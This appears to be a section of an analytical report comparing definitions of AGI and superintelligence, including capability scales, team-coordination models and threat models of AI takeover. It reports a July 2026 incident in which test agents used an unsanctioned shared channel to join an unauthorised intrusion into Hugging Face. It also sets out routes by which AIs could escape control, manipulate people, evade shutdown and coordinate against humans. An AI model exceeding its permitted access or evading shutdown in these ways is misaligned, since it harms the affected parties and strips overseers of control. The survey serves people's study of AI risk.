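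Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they replace the choice between narrow and general with five levels of breadth. Sources disagree about whether existing systems are narrow or general. Morris and colleagues classed the leading systems of about 2024 as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI, but O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that most experts still regard ChatGPT as narrow.

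Percentiles also end at 100, so the scale can't distinguish between systems that outperform every human. A general system slightly better than the best human at everything would share level 5 with one that could do a century of research in an afternoon. The lower levels are harder to apply than they look, because placing a system at the 90th percentile requires testing people on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, criticizes existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

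*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a scale that stops even earlier, at the level of a well-educated adult. It scores ten domains, each worth at most 10 percentage points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 3 points out of 10 for speed and none for storing long-term memories. The cap on each domain usefully prevents extraordinary mathematical ability from compensating for a missing memory. But a system that settles a famous conjecture gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that matches an educated adult, and a superintelligence could get the same total score, 100%, as a well-educated adult.

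*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this definition for naming its comparator precisely and for drawing on a century of psychological testing, but points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether a system passes if it performs well only when prompted. Despite the cap, strengths also partly make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the total is an arithmetic mean, so GPT-5's complete lack of memory storage lowered its score by only 10 points. A geometric mean multiplies the domain scores together, so that one zero would have reduced the total to zero.

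*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses a geometric mean to combine ten measures, including autonomy, planning and economic output, into an index. To reach its superintelligence level, a system must also beat groups of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically clear margin. The index can't identify this level by itself, because each measure stops at 1 once the system reaches a target such as the performance of an expert team. Chojecki therefore needed a direct comparison with a stronger human opponent to define a level beyond human performance.

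### Google DeepMind's bar for ASI

Genewein and colleagues require a system to beat even stronger human competition. To count as ASI, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It must do this faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", and on virtually every kind of task that people care about. With 30,000 experts, the humans would put 300,000 person-years into each problem, and the system would have about a year to produce a better result.

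The definition compares a machine's performance with the best result people could achieve, either as a group of the ideal size or through their best individual. For designing an airliner, that means a large organisation. For writing a novel, it probably means one novelist, because a large group would get in each other's way. Millions of copies of a machine can count as one system, which avoids the question Bostrom struggled with in 1998 of whether a network counts as a single intellect.

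The 2010 cutoff prevents the experts from building an ASI to do the task. They would have search engines and scientific software but no large language models, and ten years would not be enough to build a superintelligence with those tools. The cutoff also keeps the standard fixed, because if the experts could use current technology, each advance in AI would give them better tools and raise the standard that AI had to meet.

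This solves the problem but makes the definition somewhat less useful for strategy. Anyone who opposes or competes with an ASI will have the technology available at the time, possibly including other AI systems that are nearly as good. A system could far outperform the experts of 2010 but be only slightly ahead of its actual rivals.

Genewein and colleagues considered a different test, "human obsolescence", under which a system is ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people helping it. They rejected it for two reasons. First, it might be much harder to meet, because people could go on adding something useful long after AI had overtaken any human organisation. Second, the name suggests that people would no longer matter. Even if they could contribute nothing to the thinking, they would still have to use the system and decide which results were worth having.

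They also leave a gap between their AGI, which has roughly median human ability, and their ASI. A system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, but doesn't surpass them, falls between the two.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, at least if we consider groups of AI systems. Their main reason is that digital systems have advantages over brains, and these grow with computing power. AI systems can work faster, copy themselves exactly, read several books in seconds and memorise large parts of the internet. They can also move to better hardware, or stop for a year and resume where they left off. Copies can share what they learn much more directly than people can. Two copies of a model could pool the adjustments that training made to each of them, whereas two engineers who have worked on different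 bridges have to explain their experience in words, and much of it gets lost.

Some of the differences favour brains, which may use less energy than machines. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that brains also benefit from how slowly people communicate. People can say only a few words a second, so they have to form compact ideas about the world, which a machine that can transmit everything may never need to do. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of these ideas, but Genewein and colleagues don't know whether it passes on enough.

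By one estimate, hardware performance grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about 11 a year, or roughly 10. If tenfold growth continued for a decade, ten billion copies of an AI system could run for every one that can run today. Even if spending stopped growing, costs would fall by a factor of about 4 a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. These are extrapolations, and better models may need much more computing power per copy. But DeepMind's bar for ASI applies to all the copies together, so cheap copies could bring a system closer to ASI even if no copy became more intelligent, provided that they worked well as a team.

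### When a team beats a better individual

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in October, presents an economic model of how much a team adds. For example, a coder might have skills of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer might have skills of 1 in coding and 9 in writing. The model combines the two skills with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number, so each person alone scores 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. As a team, they average 5 in each skill, so they score 5.

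An AI with skills of 4 and 4 would score 4, making it more than twice as good as either person. Any test that compared it with people one at a time would rank it above both, but it would still lose to the team. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage "mosaic intelligence". More copies of the AI don't help, because they all have the same skills and their average is still 4 and 4.

The result depends on using the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average, the coder would score 5 alone, and forming a team would add nothing. The harmonic mean suits a software product, where brilliant code is little use if nobody can understand the instructions. It suits the search for a mathematical proof less well, since one member's excellent idea may be enough.

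Imas and colleagues treat coordination, the ability to work well with others, as a skill separate from competence. Competence determines how much a team of a given size produces, while coordination determines how large the team can usefully become. As a group grows, its members can specialise more, but they also spend more time in meetings and misunderstand one another more often. In the worked example, output per worker is highest when the team has 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1 members, where *c* is their average coordination. The best size is 6 if *c* is 0.75 and 57 if *c* is 0.97. Once *c* reaches 1, a larger team always produces more per member. Imas and colleagues admit that this formula is somewhat ad hoc.

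Individual tests don't measure the value of coordination. One worker in the example scores only 1 on each of two skills but 0.97 on coordination. Alone, she would produce about 2.4 units, less than anyone else. When she joins six specialists, the team's output rises from about 83 to 91.

The model uses both kinds of skill to distinguish four kinds of AI.

| Regime | Task skills | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
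| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best human on every task | At least the human average, but below 1 |
| Supercompetent AI | Above every human on every task | No higher than 1 |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best human on every task | Above 1 |
| ASI | Above every human on every task | Above 1 and above every human |

A supercompetent AI outperforms everyone at coding and writing, which would satisfy many definitions of superintelligence, but in the example its copies still work best in groups of about seven. A supercooperative AI could be worse than the best coders and writers and still supply a large market as one giant firm. Legg helped write the 2007 paper, DeepMind's report and this model, but only the model includes coordination in its definition of ASI.

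### How well AI agents work together now

Copies of one model can hand over an entire piece of work without summarising it, and they don't compete for promotion. Imas and colleagues nevertheless describe today's AI agents as fairly poor at coordinating. They cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that systems of several language-model agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, often because agents lost information when passing work along or failed to check it properly. This doesn't show that a single agent would have done better. Kim and colleagues (2025) provide a more useful comparison. They found that adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the last, and that unorganised groups of agents amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times.

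Those results come from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is less precise. Toby Ord's work (2026) suggests that adding agents brings roughly half the benefit of having one agent reason longer. In September 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. This is one insider's estimate, but he had little obvious reason to play down his company's work on teams of agents. OpenAI's researchers have also found that agents trained to cooperate tend to end up working separately.

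The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is the hardest case to interpret. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity test. They found a shared storage area and used it to exchange some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Imas and colleagues present this as a breakdown of organisation, because the agents shared false beliefs about how the test was graded and didn't simply do their assigned work. It was a breakdown from the point of view of whoever set the task, but hundreds of agents also organised a joint operation that nobody had asked for, using a channel they hadn't been given. This looks more like poor control than an inability to coordinate, and it is a reason not to infer from failures at office work that a large group of agents would be harmless.

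### System X on these scales

We can't use the Legg-Hutter score to judge whether System X is superintelligent, because nobody can compute the score or say where humans fall on it. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, System X is at least a narrow Virtuoso in software and mathematics. As a general system it is Competent at best, because the scale compares systems with skilled adults, and System X negotiates and plans only as well as an average person.

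The result is closer under DeepMind's bar, but System X is not ASI because it does not excel at virtually all tasks. In software and mathematics, the million copies would finish 300,000 years of expert work in about 11 days if the work divided perfectly. If every step depended on the previous one, ten years of work would take one year, which just meets the speed condition, but the result would probably be no better than the experts' own. In negotiation and long-term planning, System X would lose to a group that included the world's best negotiators and planners.

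The model in *Organizing Intelligence* shows why more copies would not fix the weakness. Suppose a leading expert has a skill of 9 and an average person has 5. Each copy then has 9 in software and 5 in negotiation, and scores 6.4. A million copies have the same average skills, so they get the same score. If a human programmer with the same skills works with a negotiator who has 5 in software and 9 in negotiation, their team averages 7 in both skills and scores 7. The two people would do better work per head, but System X could do vastly more of it.

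System X cannot be ASI in this model either, because it doesn't surpass the best human at every task. It could be a minimal AGI or a supercooperative one, depending on how well the copies coordinate, which its description doesn't specify. If the copies coordinate at the average human level in the example, they would work best as about 143,000 separate teams of seven, but above the threshold they would work best as a single organisation of a million.

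## Superintelligence as the ability to win against human opposition

The scales described so far count all of a system's skills, but governments care about some skills much more than others. Some writers therefore define the threshold by the abilities that give a system power, and ask whether it could get its way when people try to stop it.

An early version comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), which lists "advanced capability" as one mark of a dangerous system. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes this as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. "Some set" is a much lower bar than "virtually all domains", but Carlsmith adds two requirements that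 AlphaGo doesn't meet. The system must make plans, and it must have "strategic awareness", meaning it can work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or stopped people from turning it off.

MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, defines ASI as AI that surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Any system that met this definition would have the abilities on Carlsmith's list, but the definition, like other broad ones, excludes a system that surpasses humans only in military ability.

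### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book names six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists the tasks each one covers.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
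| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the other tasks |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A program that finds more security holes than any company doesn't have the hacking superpower if all the world's security teams together, using their own software, find as many. A system could also lose a superpower without getting any worse if the rest of the world caught up.

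He thought an AI with one of these abilities could use it to gain others. For example, an AI good at AI research might build the social skills it lacked. An AI good at manipulation might persuade researchers to improve it, and one with enough money could hire them. But some of these routes depend on people continuing to cooperate. Two commenters on *Superintelligence 8* disagreed about a trading program that gathers trillions of dollars. One feared that its owners would use the money to develop more powerful AI. The other replied that the world would first shut down electronic trading and require anyone who wanted shares to sign for them in person, on paper. This reply may overestimate how quickly governments would notice, especially if the program spread its gains over thousands of accounts. But unlike a stolen weapon, wealth is useful only while other people honour the contracts behind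 it.

Bostrom also considered an agent with no opponents, which he called a "wise singleton" if it was patient, internally coordinated and careful about existential risks. He thought human intelligence would be enough for a wise singleton to eventually take over much of the accessible universe. If he is right, an AI would need superhuman ability mainly because others might resist it, which is a good reason to measure its ability against theirs.

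The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that humans came to dominate the planet because their brains were slightly larger and more complex than those of other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not dominate the planet. This is a strong objection to treating intelligence as a measure of danger. It is a weaker objection to the superpowers, because Bostrom defines them by comparison with everyone else's abilities, though it makes it less certain that a very intelligent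 system would have any.

### Strategically superhuman agents

In early 2025, Ben Weinstein-Raun (benwr on the forum LessWrong) proposed a threshold based only on strategic ability. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (Weinstein-Raun, 2025) recommends watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. He complains that the usual milestones, including AGI and superintelligence, are deliberately defined without specifying which capabilities matter.

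Weinstein-Raun says strategic skill currently includes at least three abilities. The first is predicting the world accurately in some broad domain, especially people and groups. The second is social skill, such as persuading, manipulating, delegating and building coalitions. The third is planning and acquiring resources over several years, and adjusting when circumstances change. The humans who have these skills tend to be world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, so he is especially afraid of attempts to build AI systems for those jobs.

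He claims that AI agents will not threaten humanity's existence until they reach human level at strategy, but probably will soon afterwards. Humans would then be "more like pawns than players", he says, unless the agents' goals are compatible with human interests or there are reliable limits on what the agents can do.

Such an agent might exist before AGI. It might not be able to solve a Rubik's Cube with its own hands, but it could pay or persuade somebody to do it. Weinstein-Raun also considers the opposite case, in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly but never become superhuman strategists. A fast research loop would leave little time for dealing with live humans, so the systems would have to learn about people almost entirely from other data. He doesn't find this plausible but doesn't rule it out.

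Weinstein-Raun's claim that danger comes "no sooner" than human-level strategy looks too strong. His three components leave out science and engineering, which Carlsmith and Bostrom both include. An agent that could design a pandemic virus and find one person willing to make it would hardly need a coalition to kill people, though it might gain nothing from their deaths. Weinstein-Raun could reply that his list says "at least" and add technology to it, which would bring his threshold close to Carlsmith's.

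He accepts that the milestone is as vague as the others, but thinks it gets closer to the central problem. There is no accepted test of strategic skill, partly because it is hard to tell a good general from a lucky one. RAND's *AI as Strategist* describes experiments in which AI models reacted to one another's moves in strategic scenarios. The experiments suggested that agents might make dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation could drift towards conflict. RAND admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and playing against other models doesn't show how the models would do against an experienced general staff.

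### Whether people can stay ahead

One commenter on the proposal pointed out that people will have AI too. If AI advisers make the best human groups better at strategy, an agent has to beat those improved groups, and it might never do so, however powerful AI becomes. Weinstein-Raun was happy for the standard to change. He said it always has, and gave the example of crowdfunding, which made new kinds of coordination possible. He agreed that people might stay ahead in principle, but this wasn't his main hope, because AI agents could use many of the same improvements. For example, an agent working against a ministry could buy the same forecasting software. He gave brain-computer interfaces and "superbabies" as exceptions that AI agents couldn't use in the same way.

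His answer deals with tools but not with who starts out with the resources. Governments and companies already have factories, armies and bank accounts, and an agent that copies their methods still has to acquire those resources. On the other hand, better advisers protect people only if they are loyal to them. A ministry would gain little from an AI adviser that secretly cooperated with the agent it was supposed to contain.

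Another commenter imagined a small agent on a laptop, with bad goals, hardly any money, and no limits placed on its abilities, and argued that humanity surely wouldn't have lost the moment somebody switched it on. Weinstein-Raun replied that his definition concerns strategic action, which takes more than strategic reasoning. An agent sealed inside a perfect simulation has no strategic power, and the one on the laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. The commenter still doubted that even those groups are very powerful without many resources, but agreed that a system with superhuman strategy and $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage".

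This reply saves the definition but makes it harder to use. The same model might qualify while running a large company but not while running on a laptop, so testing it before release couldn't establish whether it is superintelligent. A lack of money isn't lasting protection either, because acquiring resources is one of the three skills. An agent that starts with $10,000 has to double its money about 20 times to reach $10 billion, which gives people two decades to notice if each doubling takes a year, but less than two years if each takes a month. It would be clearer to ask first how the agent would do against the best human groups with an equal budget, and then how quickly it could acquire that budget.

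The same commenter doubts more generally that strategy is decisive. *Maybe we could call this something like “Strategic Determinism”* argues that training on narrow tasks will bring many of the gains people expect from great strategy. For instance, building a large program is hard mainly because the AI system has to keep track of a lot of context and make sound design decisions. This seems right about programming but is less convincing about a war or a takeover bid, where the other side changes its plans in response.

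### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems might not need any superhuman skill to defeat humanity, by which he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022), from his blog Cold Takes, considers systems that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He thought such systems could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

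The argument relies on training a model taking far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for one year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and their numbers might reach billions.

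Both figures came from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky chose an arrival date of around 2036 and assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Under the central estimate, the same computing power used for training could have run only about 30 million copies. He also noted that the numbers would be larger if AI arrived later, because more computing power would be available by then.

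People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky thought a large population of AIs would find servers that were safe from shutdown, perhaps by recruiting human allies to rent them. He also didn't expect AIs with different owners to keep one another in check if most of them shared an interest in defeating humans. But the essay assumes from the start that the AIs coordinate, and its argument depends heavily on that assumption. If most AIs sided with people, people would have the advantage of numbers. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 after he had joined Anthropic, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the need for AIs at different companies to coordinate.

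His estimate of copies is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers can start from real data centres. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated about 7 million for OpenAI alone, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on software tasks GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a day of human work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million combines the two methods.

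These workers can do only the tasks that AI could already do in 2025. The estimate is also based on the hardware OpenAI used to run its models, whereas Karnofsky imagined a developer reusing all the computing power that had gone into training a future system. So the lower number doesn't refute him. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates a similar number, 6.8 million, for the whole world in early 2026. That figure comes from a personal blog and assumes each worker produces about 100 tokens a second throughout a 160-hour month, so it doesn't show that the number had stopped growing.

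Growth could close the gap fairly soon. Genewein and colleagues describe effective computing power growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, 7 million workers would become 300 million in about 20 months, provided that each copy needed no more computing power than before. That would be in 2027, nine years before Karnofsky's 2036, so 300 million copies no longer seems extravagant. It is much less certain that each copy will have a person's full range of skills, or that the copies will act together.

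### Surviving without people

Even 300 million copies would need somebody to keep the power stations running. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, used her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to propose a milestone for AI that no longer needs people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes an AI population that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to mine quartz, make chips and maintain the power supply, and it would have to find new materials as the old ones ran out. An AI that is able to do this work is still not self-sufficient if it relies on people to do it, for example to run the power stations.

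The self-sufficiency milestone is tied more closely to human extinction than to power. AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would soon stop running too. But rulers can depend on the people they rule, as kings depended on farmers for food, and Cotra accepts that AIs might take over the world while still needing people for physical work. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

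Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they disagree mostly about robots. Lee points out that human hands are extremely good at handling objects, and a human body lasts for decades while a robot may soon need repair. He also thinks much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook, so if they all disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and she expects companies to train AI on the workers' knowledge because it would be profitable.

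Denain and Rivière's *How fast could robot production scale up* supports Lee's point that robots, unlike software, take time to manufacture. But manufacturing alone doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 20 million after ten doublings. That is roughly the same scale as the tens of millions of people Cotra guesses are needed to sustain today's AI population. The robots would have to be as capable and durable as those people, though, which Lee doubts.

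That number of people may be a better guide for policy than full self-sufficiency, because it shows how much leverage humans still have. If AI needs tens of millions of workers, they can shut it down by refusing to work. Once AI needs only a few thousand, Cotra argues, a small group could keep it running, willingly or under threat. Lee expects the number to stay far higher, because someone has to be present at each mine and each broken cable. Nobody has yet carefully counted how many people AI would need.

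A later post in Planned Obsolescence applies the same idea to one sector at a time. AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when removing the people would no longer cut output to zero, and "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors couldn't feed anyone if all human farm work stopped. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and might reach parity and then supremacy in a few more years.

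Cotra expects every country to depend on an entirely automated military by the time AI reaches supremacy in producing chips, power and everything else it runs on. AI systems could then trivially take over the world if they wanted to. Supremacy is much closer to winning against human opposition than self-sufficiency is, since a small AI colony could be self-sufficient and still lose to an ordinary army. But calling this takeover trivial means assuming that the automated armies of rival countries would act together, as Karnofsky does.

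### System X against human opponents

System X comes closest to a superpower in intelligence amplification. Denain and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 10,000 people in total, while System X does the work of 10 million programmers. But it may still need people to choose its experiments, and rival developers' AI systems count as part of the civilisation it has to outperform. It might also qualify in hacking, depending on how good the world's defences are. Its economic output would be enormous for one company, but 10 million workers are only 0.2% of the world's working-age population. There is no basis for calling its strategy or manipulation superhuman.

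System X isn't strategically superhuman either, because it negotiates and makes long-term plans only as well as an average person. This verdict could mislead a rival of the system's owners. A government that combined System X with its own best strategists might outmanoeuvre every competitor, even though System X alone would fail Weinstein-Raun's test.

Karnofsky's argument fits it better, since each copy has at least average human ability at everything in its description. In a year, the copies do about a thirtieth as much work as the 300 million in his argument. If the number of copies grew tenfold a year, they would make up the difference in about 18 months. They would still have to act together and deal with any AIs that defended people.

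System X is not self-sufficient. If everyone died tomorrow, it would keep running until the power failed, which in most places would probably take days. Its owners could make it less dependent on people by buying robots, without making it any more intelligent.

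## Definitions by effect, and the case against the concept

The definitions covered so far describe what a system can do. A definition by effect instead counts any AI that changes the world enough as superintelligent, whatever its abilities. Some critics go further and want to drop the word superintelligence altogether, because they think power depends mainly on tools, institutions and access.

### Transformative AI

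Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was working out what Open Philanthropy should fund, so he wanted a term for whatever AI would affect the most people most deeply. The definition does not require the AI to be conscious or to resemble a human mind in any other way.

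Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition with three alternatives. An AI system qualifies if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit with driving such a transition. It also qualifies if it could do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half its wages, in 2016, for about what human workers cost. The third alternative is surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology that drives the transition directly.

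Because the definition is neutral about the cause, it includes systems that most definitions of superintelligence leave out. An AI that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it couldn't manage a shop. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, partly because he saw many ways to meet such a broad definition. If five independent routes each had a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 14%, while a definition that required all five to succeed would have a negligible chance of being met.

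The drawback is that nobody can confirm a transition until it has happened. The historian Arnold Toynbee popularised the term "industrial revolution" in lectures in the early 1880s, more than a century after the change began in Britain. Forecasters often define the transition by a number, such as a tenfold increase in the economic growth rate, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked. If the world economy grew by 30% a year instead of 3%, it would double in under three years instead of 23. Growth can at least be measured, but the figures would come out afterwards, and it would take several years of data to rule out a temporary boom.

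Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages avoids the delay, because researchers could check what an AI system can do before anyone employs it, but this makes it a test of capability again. He also acknowledged that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. For example, a system that could do most of the world's jobs would meet the detailed definition even if governments banned it and it never transformed anything.

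A definition by effect also can't support predictions about effects. "Transformative AI will change the world" is true by definition, so it doesn't help a government decide which systems to watch. Open Philanthropy found that most people who came across the definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about AI bringing a "4th industrial revolution".

### Capability, deployment and transformation

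Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that people often treat as one. The first is capability, when a system with some ability exists, probably only inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when many people use that ability in products or at work. The third is transformation, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or relations between countries become large enough to measure.

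These stages can be far apart, as they were with electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear. Many factory owners later replaced their steam engines with electric motors but left the machines lined up along the shafts that the engine had turned, and gained little. To get the productivity gains, owners had to rearrange whole factories around the production line, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, retells this history from the work of the economic historian Paul David. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the paper.

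Narayanan gives a current example in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is a product built with it. People who aren't programmers start making simple apps of their own only after such a product exists.

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that wording can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, so some of the 69-year gap may come from how the questions were worded.

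AI might not take as long as electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable system could help with its own deployment by, for example, writing the software that connects it to a company's records. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, trying a product is different from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Those numbers are old now, but the distinction still matters because a hospital would have to change how everyone works before it could rely on AI to manage its wards.

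Each stage matters for different decisions. A government can wait for employment statistics before it retrains workers, but a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as one malicious person has it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend basing safety measures on capability and basing labour and education policy on economic effects. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

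### Superintelligent services without a superintelligent agent

Neither Bostrom's definition nor Karnofsky's specifies whether one agent would have all the abilities. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) against expecting such an agent. He thought developers would build a growing range of AI services, each doing a bounded task and then stopping. A company that wanted a new aircraft might use one service to propose designs, another to simulate them and a third to estimate costs, while its engineers chose between the results. Each service could be far better than any human at its task without having any plans for the world.

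Drexler called the end result "comprehensive AI services", a set of services that together would do everything people wanted done, including developing new services. He accepted Good's point that AI would speed up AI research, but in his account the feedback loop runs through the whole research industry, and no program in it has to rewrite itself or try to become more intelligent. One service designs a chip, another prepares training data, another tests the new model, and developers put the improvements into their next products.

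If Drexler is right, there is no single superintelligence whose goals decide the future, and strategists should pay more attention to who buys the services and how they use them. Developers could also have superhuman services check one another's work. A separately trained service might look for hidden dangers in the aircraft design, and it would gain nothing by letting one through. Superintelligence would not arrive on a particular day, since translation might become superhuman ten years before surgery did. Human misuse would still be a concern, because a dictator could rent superhuman surveillance.

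The usual reply is that developers are joining services into agents because customers want finished jobs. Work stops whenever a person has to carry a result from one service to the next. AI coding tools used to suggest the next few lines, and now they plan a change, edit the files, run the tests and fix what fails. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, using the time the tasks take human professionals. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and reached nearly five hours with Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more.

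Longer tasks don't refute Drexler by themselves. A two-day job is still bounded if the system stops at the end, keeps no aims of its own and returns any money and access it was given. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more serious problem for him, because OpenAI had given each agent a separate, bounded task. Services can apparently become more like a joint agent without a developer deciding to combine them. The market alone therefore probably won't produce Drexler's world, and developers would have to choose it and then enforce it.

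### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the concept

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is incoherent. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference in power to knowledge and technology, and they see AI as one more technology. They therefore propose studying power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They consider intelligence poorly defined, especially across species, and don't think anyone can measure it on a single scale. On his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly similarly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.

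People use tools and make other intelligences part of their own abilities, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people working with AI's help, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. They agree that speed is a real human weakness. In chess, a person with a computer can hardly do better than follow the computer's advice. But they think very few real-world tasks are like chess. Controlling a nuclear reactor requires superhuman speed, so engineers automate the fast parts and keep people in charge of the whole plant.

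For many other tasks, they think the world itself limits performance. If one candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election, the best possible forecaster will still be wrong 40% of the time. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Some tests of AI persuasion measure only whether subjects believe a claim. Others measure whether subjects will give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often do this willingly, so success at raising donations would not refute the prediction.

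The condition about self-interest makes the prediction easier to defend but less reassuring. An AI might get a laboratory to make something for it by paying the usual price. The staff might then be acting against their own interests without any reason to think so.

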